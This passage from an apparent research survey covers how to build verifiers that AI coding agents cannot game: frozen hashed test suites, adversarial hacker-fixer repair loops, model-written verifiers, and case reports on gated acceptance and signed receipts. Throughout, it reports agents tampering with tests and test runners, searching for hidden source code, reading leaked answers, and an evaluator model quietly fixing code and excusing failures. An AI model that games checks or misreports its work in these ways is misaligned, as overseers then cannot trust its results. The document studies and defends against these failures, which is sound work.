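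This weaker separation lets the verifier measure speed, which SplitBench cannot do, but the timing is trustworthy only if the container's permissions hold. In 18 of the tasks, the agent must make a library faster without changing its output. The verifier builds its own reference copy and timing program, confirms that it is timing the function the library actually uses, and checks correctness and speed on different inputs. The agent earns credit for a step only if the output is correct and the speedup exceeds that of the reference solution.

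Zeng, Liu and Lin attacked their own verifiers during development. Whenever an attack succeeded, they added a check and tested it against the attack and the reference solutions. They report examples of what they fixed but no success rate for attacks on the finished verifiers, so their results can't be compared with the 64 passes in 307 attempts at SplitBench.

Their runs show why the agent's own report is a poor basis for acceptance. When an agent said a step was complete and mentioned no shortcomings, the verifier still failed the step 57 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for all steps. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1's program for laying out web pages passed every public test but handled one layout feature incorrectly. The public tests checked that feature twice, while the hidden tests checked it 22 times.

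Under the strict rules, a task counts as solved only if every step passes, so the chance of wrongly failing a project grows with its length. If a verifier wrongly failed a hypothetical 2 percent of correct steps, about 15 percent of perfect eight-step projects would count as failures. Zeng, Liu and Lin acknowledge that some of their verifiers may reject valid work. A common cause of such errors is a package that fails to install during grading. Harbor, whose task format the benchmark uses, lets task authors install packages in the verifier's container in advance.

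### Replaying a web application

*ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new verifier for web applications. An agent gets an application with missing features and a working version whose source code it cannot see. It uses the working version through a browser to learn what the missing features do, then writes the code for them. On a planning board, for example, it might have to restore the ability to create cards and edit their titles.

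The agent can compare the two versions as often as it likes to get detailed guidance for its search. For acceptance, a trusted controller sends the agent's source code to a separate verifier. The verifier applies the code to a clean copy of the task, rebuilds the application, resets its stored data and replays recorded browser actions. It then checks for the expected results, such as the new title appearing on the card. Anything that worked only because of state from the agent's last browser session will fail.

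This replay depends on hermetic conditions. Each recording starts from the same stored data and the same time of day, and the server, database and browser all use one shifted clock. A booking page that shows dates relative to "today" therefore shows the same dates whenever the verifier runs. Even so, 375 of the 2,350 recorded behaviours failed a later replay check, and the researchers discarded them. A team that used such recordings in a gate without first checking that they replay reliably would probably reject many correct candidates.

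For each task, Kim and colleagues also required the tests for the missing feature to fail on the incomplete application and pass once the researchers restored the original code. This catches tests that accept everything or reject the right answer, but not tests that accept a plausible mistake. The SplitBench conversions included wrong solutions to check whether the tests accepted some of those mistakes.

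Nine models each attempted 300 tasks. In 7.2 percent of runs, the agent tried to obtain the missing code in some other way, such as by looking for the application's source online or searching the project's history. The rate ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 19 percent for Grok 4.6. The set-up blocks these routes, so the figures count attempts, not false passes. Kim and colleagues caution that they did not design the system as a general sandbox for hostile code. It is better suited to agents that look for shortcuts within a task than to agents that attack the verifier.

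### Comparing outputs outside the container

MirrorCode, another 2026 benchmark, is closer to SplitBench. Agents in MirrorCode study how a program behaves and rebuild it without seeing its source code. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the grader compares outputs outside the containers that run the agent's code, but it handles only programs whose output must match a reference. That restriction should make the grader much simpler to build, because the same comparison can serve many programs. SplitBench has to translate each benchmark's own tests, which can introduce errors.

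For a date function, a team could use MirrorCode's approach without building anything as general as SplitBench. The function would run in a closed container. The grader would send it dates and, outside the container, compare its answers with those of a trusted calendar. This would work well because the correct answer is a short value that does not depend on how the function works.

Even when the reference answers are kept outside the sandbox, the grader must check the tools inside it. In the *Avalon-M1* environment, agents have administrator rights in their sandbox, so they could alter any program used to check it. A hash of those programs would prove nothing if the hashing tool were in the same sandbox, because agents could alter that tool too. A server outside the sandbox therefore holds the reference answers and does the checking. It fetches a list of the tools and graded inputs, with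 the time each file last changed, and compares it with a list made before the agent started.

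## Experiments on freezing and repairing tests

The SplitBench conversions had to keep each benchmark's original tests, so weak tests in 34 of the 180 tasks still let wrong work pass. Those tests need repair, but a gate is reliable only if nobody changes its tests while an agent is trying to pass them. An operator must therefore decide what stays fixed, for how long, and who may revise it afterwards.

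### What a frozen suite includes

The test files are only part of what determines a verdict. If the gate runs the twenty date tests in a clean container, at least five things have to stay the same:

| What to freeze | What could go wrong if it changed | How to pin it down |
|---|---|---|
| Test files | The expected result for 29 February 2023 now matches the faulty function | A hash of each file |
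| Runner settings | The runner skips the tests for impossible dates | The exact command and a hash of each settings file |
| Dependencies | A new version of a library treats two different dates as equal | A hash of each package |
| Environment image | Different time-zone data changes what "yesterday" means | A hash of the image |
| Expected number of tests | Only seventeen tests run, all pass, and the gate accepts the function | The number twenty and the tests' names, stored with the verifier |

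Each new container starts from the environment image, a stored snapshot of the operating system, tools and libraries. A label such as "latest" can later point to a different image, so it does not fix which image is used.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, reports on one model's training runs on software tasks. The model tampered with tests in about 4 percent of runs and with the software that runs them in about 8 percent. Runs with tampered tests passed 47 percent of the time, and runs with tampered test software passed 41 percent, compared with 60 percent overall. These pass rates may be lower because the team had already hardened the environments, but also because the model may tamper mostly when it is stuck.

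A verifier's dependencies are easy to overlook. In one task that Zeng and colleagues used to study verifier repair, the agent had to fix a fault in Astropy, an astronomy library. The tests belonged to the verifier and ran in a fresh container, but they compared results using a function from a numerical library, and the candidate's code could alter that function during the run. Hashing the library's files would not have prevented this, because the files did not change. The eventual repair put the comparisons directly into the tests, and later repairs required every test to run to the end.

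The expected number of tests matters because an accurate report can still mislead. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the graders of 267 tasks from existing benchmarks. On 35 of the 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes. On three SWE-bench tasks, the grader misread the output and gave full credit when it counted no tests, so a patch that changed nothing could pass.

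### How content hashes hold a suite fixed

SHA-256, a common way to compute a content hash, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code. Changing one character of a test gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. A gate can use hashes as follows:

1. Before the run, whoever maintains the tests hashes every item in the table and writes the codes in a list, together with the expected number of tests.
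2. The maintainer then hashes the list, which gives a single code for the whole suite, and stores it where the agent cannot write.
3. Before each verdict, the verifier hashes the copies it is about to use and compares the results with the list. If anything differs, it reports an infrastructure error and issues no verdict.
4. The verifier records the verdict with the suite's code and a hash of the candidate.

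The last step lets people check later exactly which tests a candidate passed. Some running systems also sign such records. In their audit, Yin and colleagues similarly required every decision to be linked to the contents of the test case and the version of the verifier.

A hash detects a change to a test file but doesn't prevent one. It doesn't help if the agent can rewrite both the file and the list of hashes, or replace the program that compares them. It also doesn't show whether a test is correct, so an unchanged test that expects the wrong date still passes the hash check.

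### The mistakes a frozen suite preserves

The main objection to immutable tests is that they may reject valid solutions, and SWE-bench shows how serious this problem is. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three reviewers for each. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers flagged 61 percent for tests that could reject valid solutions, and that the screening discarded 68 percent. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks drawn from the rest.

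Careful screening did not remove all the errors. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 82 of the problems (59.4 percent) had tests that reject correct solutions.

OpenAI chose these problems because models failed them, so 59.4 percent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems mean that at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which leaves about 95 failures, and faulty tests could account for many of them. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier audit, which found that 26 of the 500 tasks still had tests with the opposite fault of accepting wrong patches.

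OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. A few months later it audited that benchmark too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The public set has 731 tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, so the estimate would mean roughly 220 broken tasks there. OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading because they came from real software projects.

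Faults like these waste correct work. In training, they also cause the model to lose reward for correct solutions and gain it for matching the test's peculiarities.

### The argument that no fixed verifier lasts

*The Verification Horizon* extends this objection, arguing that every check only approximates what people want and that a generator trained to pass the check also learns to exploit the difference. Stronger generators find more ways to do this. The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers.

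In Rajan's audit, a stronger model found more than twice as many hackable tasks in the same test suites, which supports the premise. The Qwen team's own evidence comes from a behaviour monitor added to reinforcement learning on software tasks. The monitor checked the full record of each run against a list of suspicious patterns, such as looking up the original fix, and reduced the reward when it found one. After each training interval, a reviewing agent examined runs that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team added recurring new shortcuts to the list.

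| Average over three versions of SWE-bench | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, and the monitor found a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, and the monitor found none | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, so anyone looking only at the test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. The real improvement is hard to measure because the same monitor was used both to train the model and to count shortcuts, so a new shortcut missing from its list would count as a clean pass. The experiment also compares using a monitor with using none, so it doesn't show how much updating the list contributed.

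The conclusion does not hold for all verifiers. Checking the date function on all 146,097 days of the calendar cycle leaves a stronger generator almost nothing to exploit, and so does a proof checker with the right statement. The argument also applies mainly to training, where thousands of verdicts change the model. A finished model that submits one patch for acceptance puts far less optimization pressure on the verifier. The premise does hold for ordinary software tests, which have gaps, and better models find more of them.

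That still doesn't justify letting tests change while an agent works. An operator can freeze the suite during a run and have someone other than the generator revise it before the next one. The Qwen team similarly kept its list fixed during each training interval while a separate reviewer looked for additions. If the tests changed halfway through a run, a pass at attempt 40 would not be comparable to a pass at attempt 10, and the statistical limits calculated for a fixed set of held-out tests would no longer apply.

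### Automated attack and repair

Revising tests by hand is slow, and maintainers usually do it only after someone has exploited a gap. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the work by giving models three roles:

1. A *hacker* gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task. It may read the verifier's code.
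2. If it succeeds, a *fixer* edits a copy of the verifier to reject the exploit.
3. A *solver* attempts the task honestly. The edit takes effect only if the solver passes.

The loop ends when the hacker fails all three attempts or after ten rounds. Gemini 3 Flash served as both the hacker and the fixer, and fixers working on different tasks could share general repairs. The researchers then tested the repaired verifiers against a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not read the verifiers' code. They used KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench.

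| Share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts that passed | KernelBench, original | KernelBench, repaired | Terminal-Bench, original | Terminal-Bench, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Attacks based on published exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The verifier that the loop itself produced for KernelBench rejected every honest solution in the test, even though the KernelBench column looks like a complete success. The solver on KernelBench was a single reference solution instead of a model, and it did not use the standard way of submitting a custom program. When a repair blocked the standard way, the reference solution still passed, so the loop kept the repair. The researchers later showed the fixer the rejected honest solutions and had it relax the checks that had rejected them, which restored the 98 percent.

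Relaxing the checks left the success rates of attacks on the final verifier at zero. When the researchers relaxed the fifth-round version in the same way, the success rate of attacks without hints rose from 0 to 61 percent. An over-strict check may therefore be the only thing blocking an exploit, so anyone who loosens one has to rerun the attacks. The researchers tested only one KernelBench task, on the grounds that all the tasks share a verifier, and zero successes in 49 attacks without hints is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent.

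On Terminal-Bench the solver was a model, which prevented a collapse, but the repaired verifiers still rejected about one in seven of the honest solutions that would have passed before the repair. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical program. The fixer added a check that compared the result with the reference calculation. The check blocked agents that merely claimed success, but it also rejected honest solutions that had legitimately changed the quantity being minimised.

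Some tasks cannot be fixed by changing their tests. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

### Separation, repair and honest solutions

Several of the same researchers tried again in October 2026, this time starting from verifiers in separate containers. Zeng and colleagues used the same loop for up to 15 rounds, with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, doing the attacks and repairs on Terminal-Bench. The fixer could also change which of the agent's files reached the verifier. Each repair had to pass three checks:

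- A review rejects any repair that weakens a real check or changes what counts as completing the task.
- All stored honest solutions must still pass.
- A fresh solver, which has seen neither the reference solution nor the verifier's code, must complete the task.

The researchers tested the results on the same 102 tasks, and with the same three stronger models, as in their test of separation alone. The loop lowered the rate of false passes further, whether or not the attacker could read the verifier's code:

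| Share of attempts that passed | False passes, unaided: separated | False passes, unaided: repaired | False passes, with verifier's code: separated | False passes, with verifier's code: repaired | Honest attempts: original | Honest attempts: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.9% | 7.8% | 89.9% | 49.3% | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.1% | 12.1% | 96.1% | 63.1% | 93.1% | 91.2% |
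| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.9% | 8.2% | 78.4% | 40.2% | 80.7% | 79.1% |

Honest work hardly suffered, a clear improvement on the June experiment. But Claude Opus 5 still earned a false pass in 63 percent of attempts when it had the verifier's code, and it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 72 percent of tasks. On KernelBench, it earned a false pass in 81 percent of attempts with the code and in none without it. An operator of a public benchmark should plan for the higher rates seen with the code.

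More rounds helped, but by less each time. The first two rounds lowered Opus 5's success with the code by 19 points, and the last five lowered it by 4. Repeated rounds of attack and repair worked better than a single repair. When the fixer saw up to 15 successful attacks at once and made one repair, Opus 5 succeeded in 83 percent of attempts if the repair had to pass the checks, and in 73 percent if it did not.

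Removing all three checks from the full loop cut Opus 5's false passes with the code further, to 58 percent, but also cut its honest passes from 91 to 71 percent. An operator who measured only attacks would have picked the worse verifier. The fresh solver can find faults that the stored solutions miss. In one task, the repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the repair had left out a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. The fixer restored the file after the fresh solver failed.

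Results were worse on SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks. Opus 5 still earned false passes in 35 percent of unaided attempts after repair, and honest pass rates fell by 4 to 8 points across the three models. In all these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol judged which passes from the attack runs were false. The honest rates count every pass, including any earned through a shortcut in a run meant to be honest.

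The size of the original problem is uncertain too. The June paper counts 323 exploitable tasks among 1,968, including 13 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the October paper counts 409, including 47 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both report 3,632 recorded exploits, so the difference seems to come from how the researchers counted tasks.

### Verifiers that models write

Many tasks come with no tests, so an operator may want a model to write them. Experiments so far suggest that these tests will usually be too strict.

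Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks and had each model write a verifier for every task. They ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases, which included correct solutions written in different ways, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted 21 to 70 percent of the correct solutions and rejected 79 to 96 percent of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers had the best overall balance, accepting 67 percent of the correct solutions and rejecting 95 percent of the wrong ones.

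The high rejection rates overstate how well the verifiers detect wrong solutions, because a verifier that rejects everything also rejects every wrong solution. In the records of nine models, such verifiers caused 88 to 96 percent of the false rejections. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the verifiers rejected every case.

One of these verifiers was for a bank's customer-service task. The model wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed, so the verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. The model's own trial solution also left out the lookup, but it still never passed. Yin and colleagues examined 16 verifiers with unjustified requirements. In eight cases, the model had tested only solutions that happened to meet its requirement, and in the other eight, no correct solution had passed during its testing. The researchers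 picked these cases to explain the failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each cause is.

Veritas, Zhang and colleagues' system for writing verifiers, adds a check that runs each finished verifier on a candidate known to be wrong, such as the unmodified starting files. If the verifier accepts that candidate or crashes, the model gets one chance to rewrite the verifier, and the new version replaces the old one only if it passes the same check. On some benchmarks, the check confirms only that the verifier loads.

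Testing a verifier on a known-wrong candidate can show that it accepts everything, but not that it rejects everything. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions, which its designers had deliberately withheld from the model. Veritas still agreed with the benchmarks' official verdicts more often than seven general-purpose agent programs running the same model. An operator who has a correct solution should also test the verifier on it, and then on variations that the task allows.

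Official tests, which are mostly written by humans, tend instead to accept wrong solutions. Zhang and colleagues checked 146 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and found 23 on which an agent that did nothing received full marks. On another 33, the official verifier accepted about half of the nearly correct solutions, such as those missing one required step.

### Who may change a test, and on what evidence

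The generator should be able to dispute a test but never change it. An agent that finds a conflict between a test and the specification can stop and report it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini allowed such reports in *ImpossibleBench*, and this greatly reduced cheating by two of the models. The report should not affect the current verdict. If the test turns out to be wrong, the operator ends the run, publishes a new version of the suite with a new hash, and starts again.

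A separate maintainer should propose the revision, and someone else should approve it. The repair loops show that models can propose many of the revisions, but they need enforced limits. The Qwen team found that a model assigned to evaluate code sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests. Read-only access to the candidate code would prevent the repairs but not the excuses. None of these experiments compared human approval with approval by a model. The case for human approval is strongest when the specification is unclear, because then no test result can settle the dispute.

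The evidence should depend on the direction of the change:

- To make a test stricter, the maintainer should produce a wrong candidate that passes, and point to the requirement it breaks. After the change, that candidate must fail, all stored correct solutions must still pass, and a fresh solver must still be able to complete the task.
- To make a test looser, the maintainer should produce a correct candidate that fails, and show that the specification allows it. After the change, that candidate must pass, and the stored wrong candidates and past exploits must still fail.

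Requests to loosen a test need closer review than other requests, because an agent that cannot pass the test honestly has a reason to make them. A single failure is weak evidence that a test is wrong. Repeated failure by capable models is a good reason to investigate. OpenAI used it to choose the 138 problems in its audit, but about 40 percent of those may have had sound tests.

The stored candidates must be good enough to reveal a bad revision. Yin and colleagues checked theirs by *mutation testing*. They altered one check in a verifier at a time and required the verdict on at least one stored candidate to change. If deleting the date suite's check on 29 February 2023 changed no stored verdict, the collection would need another candidate before anyone revised the suite.

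Maintainers should also set the rule for accepting revisions before they see the results. Zhang and colleagues tried 32 rounds of changes to Veritas. In the first 11, a change needed only a positive average effect with no benchmark getting worse, and two passed. In the last seven, it needed a statistically significant gain and a repeat run with the same result, and none passed. Small apparent improvements in a verifier can easily be due to chance, and a loose rule lets them accumulate as extra checks that each reject a little more honest work.

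After a revision, the operator should run the new suite on candidates that the old one accepted and that are still in use. The operator can identify these candidates by their recorded hashes.

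## Case reports from running systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from benchmarks, where researchers choose the tasks and can check verdicts against known answers. Some teams that run agent loops in ordinary work have also described how they separate search from acceptance. Their reports reveal faults that researchers had not thought to include in experiments. The reports are weaker evidence that a design works, because the people who built each system also ran it and judged the results. No team measured how the same work would have gone without the acceptance gate.

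### A judge that scored better without its instructions

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running loops that rewrite prompts for contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. In an early loop, an LLM judge rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as robustness. A second model, the optimizer, kept rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The loop then went wrong as follows:

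1. The optimizer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder.
2. The judge had nothing to grade against and returned ordinary prose with no ratings in it.
3. The evaluation software found no ratings, so it filled in a 3 for every quality.
4. The mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings, fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop adopted the gutted prompt.

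A program that gives every codebase the same rating can have a lower mean absolute error than a judge that ranks them perfectly. If the reference ratings for three codebases are 2, 3 and 4, a judge that rates each one a point too high ranks them correctly but has a mean absolute error of 1. A program that always answers 3 has an error of 0.67.

Only a person checking the results noticed the problem. Each component had worked as designed, and the problem came from an error-handling rule that nobody had thought of as part of the metric.

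Jarmak's acceptance contract, a set of rules, fixed before the run, for accepting a candidate, would have prevented this. A reply without ratings would have received no score, and the loop would have kept the old prompt. Instead, the evaluation software treated missing evidence as a good result, like a test runner that finds no tests and reports success.

### PROCTOR's four roles and its acceptance rule

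Wahi's answer to such failures is a system called PROCTOR, which divides the loop among four roles:

- The orchestrator is the only role with tools. It runs evaluations, reads and writes files, and applies approved changes to the prompt.
- The critic reads the current prompt and the failing cases and explains why they failed. It may not suggest new wording.
- The optimizer turns that explanation into a small patch, which it can neither test nor apply.
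- The teacher grades the text of the patch, for instance on whether a new rule would hold for unseen cases. It is about as capable as the other models and can only approve or reject.

Let S be the current prompt and p a proposed patch. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check and 0 otherwise, and T(p) is 1 if the teacher approves. The orchestrator applies the patch only if

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

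where ∧ means "and". If M(p) = 0, the orchestrator rejects the patch whatever the teacher thinks of it. The teacher can also block a patch that passed the checks, but it can never rescue one that failed them.

The orchestrator then runs the patched prompt, written S ⊕ p, on the training cases, the ones the critic and optimizer may see. If R is the pass rate on those cases, the patch stays only if

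R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

If the rate falls, the optimizer gets up to three attempts to repair the patch, after which the orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

This last condition is a limited safeguard because it uses the same cases that guide the search, and a poor result on held-out cases only raises a warning. In the two contract suites, R also comes from an LLM judge, which decides whether each answer satisfies a written statement, so the mechanical comparison of pass rates depends on a model's judgments. Wahi describes a loop that learned which keywords a judge favoured and raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, although the agent had become no better at finding defects. Such a patch would pass the rule on R, so the teacher or the mechanical checks would have to catch it.

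The orchestrator is also a concern because it holds every power that the design takes away from the other roles. Wahi calls it an agent, and if a language model controls it, that model is part of the trusted computing base.

### Five layers and an accidental canary

PROCTOR's protections form five layers:

| Layer | What it does | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Hermetic sandboxes | Remove the tested agent's file tools and all earlier results | Reading the expected answers |
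| Disjoint roles | Keep any one component from both proposing and applying a change | An optimizer approving its own work |
| Deterministic checks | Reject patches that add more than one example, usually those with more than two edits, and any that call for tools or break the output format | Bloated or broken prompts |
| Frozen holdouts | Set some cases aside at the start and report only the overall pass rate on them | Fitting the prompt to the visible cases |
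| Canary cases | Include a case that no honest agent can pass | Unnoticed access to the answers |

The canary layer came from a mistake in writing a test case. One case in a suite of 47 required the agent to report the full stop in a standard contract preamble as a fatal violation. No agent would reach that answer by analyzing the contract, yet early runs passed all 47 cases. The agents could read files left over from earlier evaluations, which contained the expected answers. When Wahi removed those files and the agents' file tools, the pass rate dropped to 32 of 47 cases (68.1 percent). On each of six suites, runs with access to the answers scored 100 percent, while clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent.

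Some of that drop may come from the loss of useful tools, which the clean runs removed along with the answers. In one clean baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt told the agent to read a reference file it could no longer open. Telling the agent to skip the file fixed two of them, and moving that instruction to the top of the section fixed the other two.

A canary resembles a single *ImpossibleBench* task hidden in an ordinary suite. A perfect score triggers an audit before anyone uses the result, even if the operator doesn't know how the answers leaked. An agent could defeat the canary by failing it deliberately, though Wahi has not seen this. Auditing any run that passes the canary would be safer than auditing only perfect scores, since an agent might copy that answer and still fail other tasks. The operator also has to hide the canary from the critic. Otherwise the optimizer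 might write a rule about full stops to pass it, and a pass would no longer indicate that answers had leaked.

Frozen holdouts played a smaller role in practice than the design suggests. PROCTOR uses them only for suites with at least 20 cases, and seven of Wahi's ten suites were smaller. The best evidence of generalisation comes from the largest suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalisation. But the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

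### What PROCTOR's gates stopped and what they missed

Over about fifty iterations, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| The patch replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

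The total overstates what the gates achieved. The placeholder is the gutted prompt, which the loop adopted and a person later caught. The impossible case appears to be the one from the early runs, before the sandbox existed. The two rejections for too many examples happened because the models' shared instructions allowed three examples per patch, but the check allowed only one. That leaves nine cases in which a gate probably prevented harm.

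In six of those nine, the teacher had approved a patch that made the agent worse. One patch cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The teacher judges wording and cannot predict a prompt's effect, so only rerunning the suite revealed the damage. Rerunning took far more computation than anything else in the loop. In one recorded run, the critic, optimizer and teacher used about 15,000 tokens, and the evaluations used about 45 million. PROCTOR therefore runs its mechanical checks first, since they use almost no computation.

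Several failures remain possible. The optimizer retains the teacher's objections between retries, so a patch that passes on the third attempt may only be better at satisfying the teacher. The scan for tool instructions detects only listed phrasings. Wrong labels are even harder to guard against. A loading error had marked some faulty contracts as compliant, and an earlier loop deleted correct rules about tax clauses to match those labels. Deleting those rules raises the measured pass rate, which would count in the change's favour under the rule on R.

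Wahi also lists three kinds of failure that have no mechanical remedy. In one example, a contract illegally fixed a 36-month initial term with automatic renewal and contained a stray semicolon. The agent reported the term, and the judge failed the agent for not reporting the semicolon.

Four rounds of changes to the judge's rubric did not solve such problems. Exact agreement with the reference ratings never exceeded its starting level of 46.3 percent. It rose to 51.9 percent only after Wahi required the judge to write its reasons before its score. Wahi concludes that constraints work better than requests, but the gain was three codebases, from 25 to 28 of 54, and a model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54.

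The account is most convincing as evidence that these failures happen, because Wahi describes them in detail and several reflect badly on the system's builder. It is much weaker evidence that the five layers work, because all the models came from one family, each pass rate comes from a single run, and outsiders cannot rerun the private systems.

### A verifier that refuses when in doubt

PROCTOR decides whether to keep a change to a prompt. Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a similar gate for any task that an agent says it has finished. The agent files a claim with its supporting evidence, and a verifier with read-only access decides whether the runtime may report the task as complete. It accepts a claim c only if eleven conditions hold:

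Accept(c) = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φ₁₁

The claim must match the current objective and state that the work is fully finished. Verification must have run, the evidence must meet a minimum standard, and someone must be accountable for the task. The remaining conditions rule out outdated information, unresolved blockers or warnings, skipped reviews, recovery still in progress, and a veto.

If any condition is false or unclear, the runtime does not mark the task complete. Suppose the agent has repaired the date function and all twenty tests pass, but someone has since changed the specification. The completion claim is based on the old specification, so the verifier blocks it. The runtime then assigns the next step to a person or agent, and the claim has to go through the verifier again.

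Read-only access prevents the verifier from fixing the function and then approving its own work. If it did this quietly, the log would not distinguish the repair from the check. The Qwen team saw a model assigned to evaluate code quietly fix the code and then approve it.

Nguyen and Tran report that 1,791 of 1,800 verification events with a recorded outcome (99.5 percent) succeeded. This rate is almost useless as a measure of reliability, because nearly all the events came from tests, drills and similar sessions. Only 17 came from production work, of which nine succeeded and eight were blocked. The logs record only a generic reason for the blocks, so nobody can tell whether the eight claims should have been blocked. Nobody checked whether the nine accepted claims were correct, either. Nguyen and Tran make no claim about reliability and present the data as evidence that people can inspect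 how the gate reached its decisions.

The runtime also includes a rule-based checker that can advise but not block. It flagged 518 of 2,044 samples as risky, but only two of those were actually blocked. Nguyen and Tran kept it advisory because, as part of the gate, it would have held up the other 516 too. Their result qualifies Wahi's rule that mechanical rejections always win. A mechanical check can be wrong even though it can't be persuaded, so giving it a veto makes sense only if it rarely rejects good work.

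### Receipts signed outside the sandbox

An agent could get around either gate by forging the record of a pass or by changing the code after passing. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes a defence used in a "software factory", a system that organises many agent runs into continuous software delivery. Hua built and operates the factory for six projects, mainly in healthcare and elderly care.

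The verifier runs on a host outside the agent's sandbox. After a check, it issues a receipt signed with a private key that the agent doesn't have. Anyone with the matching public key can detect a change to the receipt. The receipt names the repository, the piece of work and the starting version of the code, and includes hashes of the checked code and of the environment. It expires within an hour.

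If an agent gets a receipt for the date function and then tidies the code, the hash no longer matches and the receipt is useless. This enforces Jarmak's rule that any change cancels the verdict. Hua tested the mechanism by trying to reuse or alter receipts:

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The receipt's contents or the signing key | Rejected: invalid signature |
| The time, past the receipt's expiry | Rejected |
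| The piece of work, starting version or environment | Rejected: receipt does not match |
| The code, after the check | Rejected: code out of date |
| Nothing | Accepted |

In trials on a real server, the verifier also rejected a deliberately broken change and accepted it after it was repaired. These results show that the rejection logic works in the cases tested. Hua did not record how many times each test ran and has no data on how often wrong work passes in production.

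No test had an agent try to reach the verifier, which is the attack that matters most for separation. The checks and the software that publishes results share a virtual machine and a user account, and the scheduler holds an administrator's credentials. Hua also does not explain how the verifier keeps its signing key away from the agent's code while running that code. If the code could read the key, it could sign its own receipts. The listed contents of a receipt don't include the test suite's version, so an agent might be able to use a receipt issued under an older, weaker suite until the receipt expired. A hash of the whole suite, as described in the previous section, would close that gap.

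A perfect receipt shows only that certain checks passed. In a comparison on one real defect, Hua's system and a general-purpose agent application each produced a repair. Both repairs passed all 73 held-out checks, which Hua had written in advance. With one of the repairs, a page still displayed "clarification needed" after the user had answered the question. No check covered that state, so the repair passed despite the error.

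Another episode shows why receipts must be backed by detailed records. One set of tests produced 9 failures and 10 errors in a restricted sandbox, but 7 failures and 12 errors in another environment, matching the counts for the original code. The sandbox might explain the difference, and the remaining failures might all be old ones. Hua can't confirm either explanation because the report contains only totals, not individual test results.

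### Independence without an error rate

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, criticize builders for insisting on an independent verifier without measuring how often it accepts bad work. None of the reports above gives this false acceptance rate. Some systems don't have an independent verifier. In an agent runtime that DeepSeek released in August 2026, a task ends when the worker declares it complete, according to the runtime's documentation.

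Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the gates in their own catalogue of 69 agent loops for legal, financial, clinical and software tasks. Most of the gates were small checking programs. The researchers took work that a gate had accepted, damaged it in a known way, and submitted it again. They knew in advance from the type of damage whether the gate should reject the result. Some of the damage was crude, such as emptying a file. For other cases, five agent programs read a loop's stated purpose, but not its checker, and wrote edits that met the literal requirement but defeated its intent. One edit kept the required heading in a confidentiality agreement but reversed the obligation beneath it.

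The team recorded 47 defects in gates that had already passed review and shipped. The count includes 14 gates that still accepted bad work after a partial repair, so there may be fewer than 47 distinct faulty gates. The most common fault was *vacuity*, where a check passes because there is nothing to check. For example, "every entry in the ledger balances" is true of an empty ledger, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. The usual repair is to require a minimum number of items.

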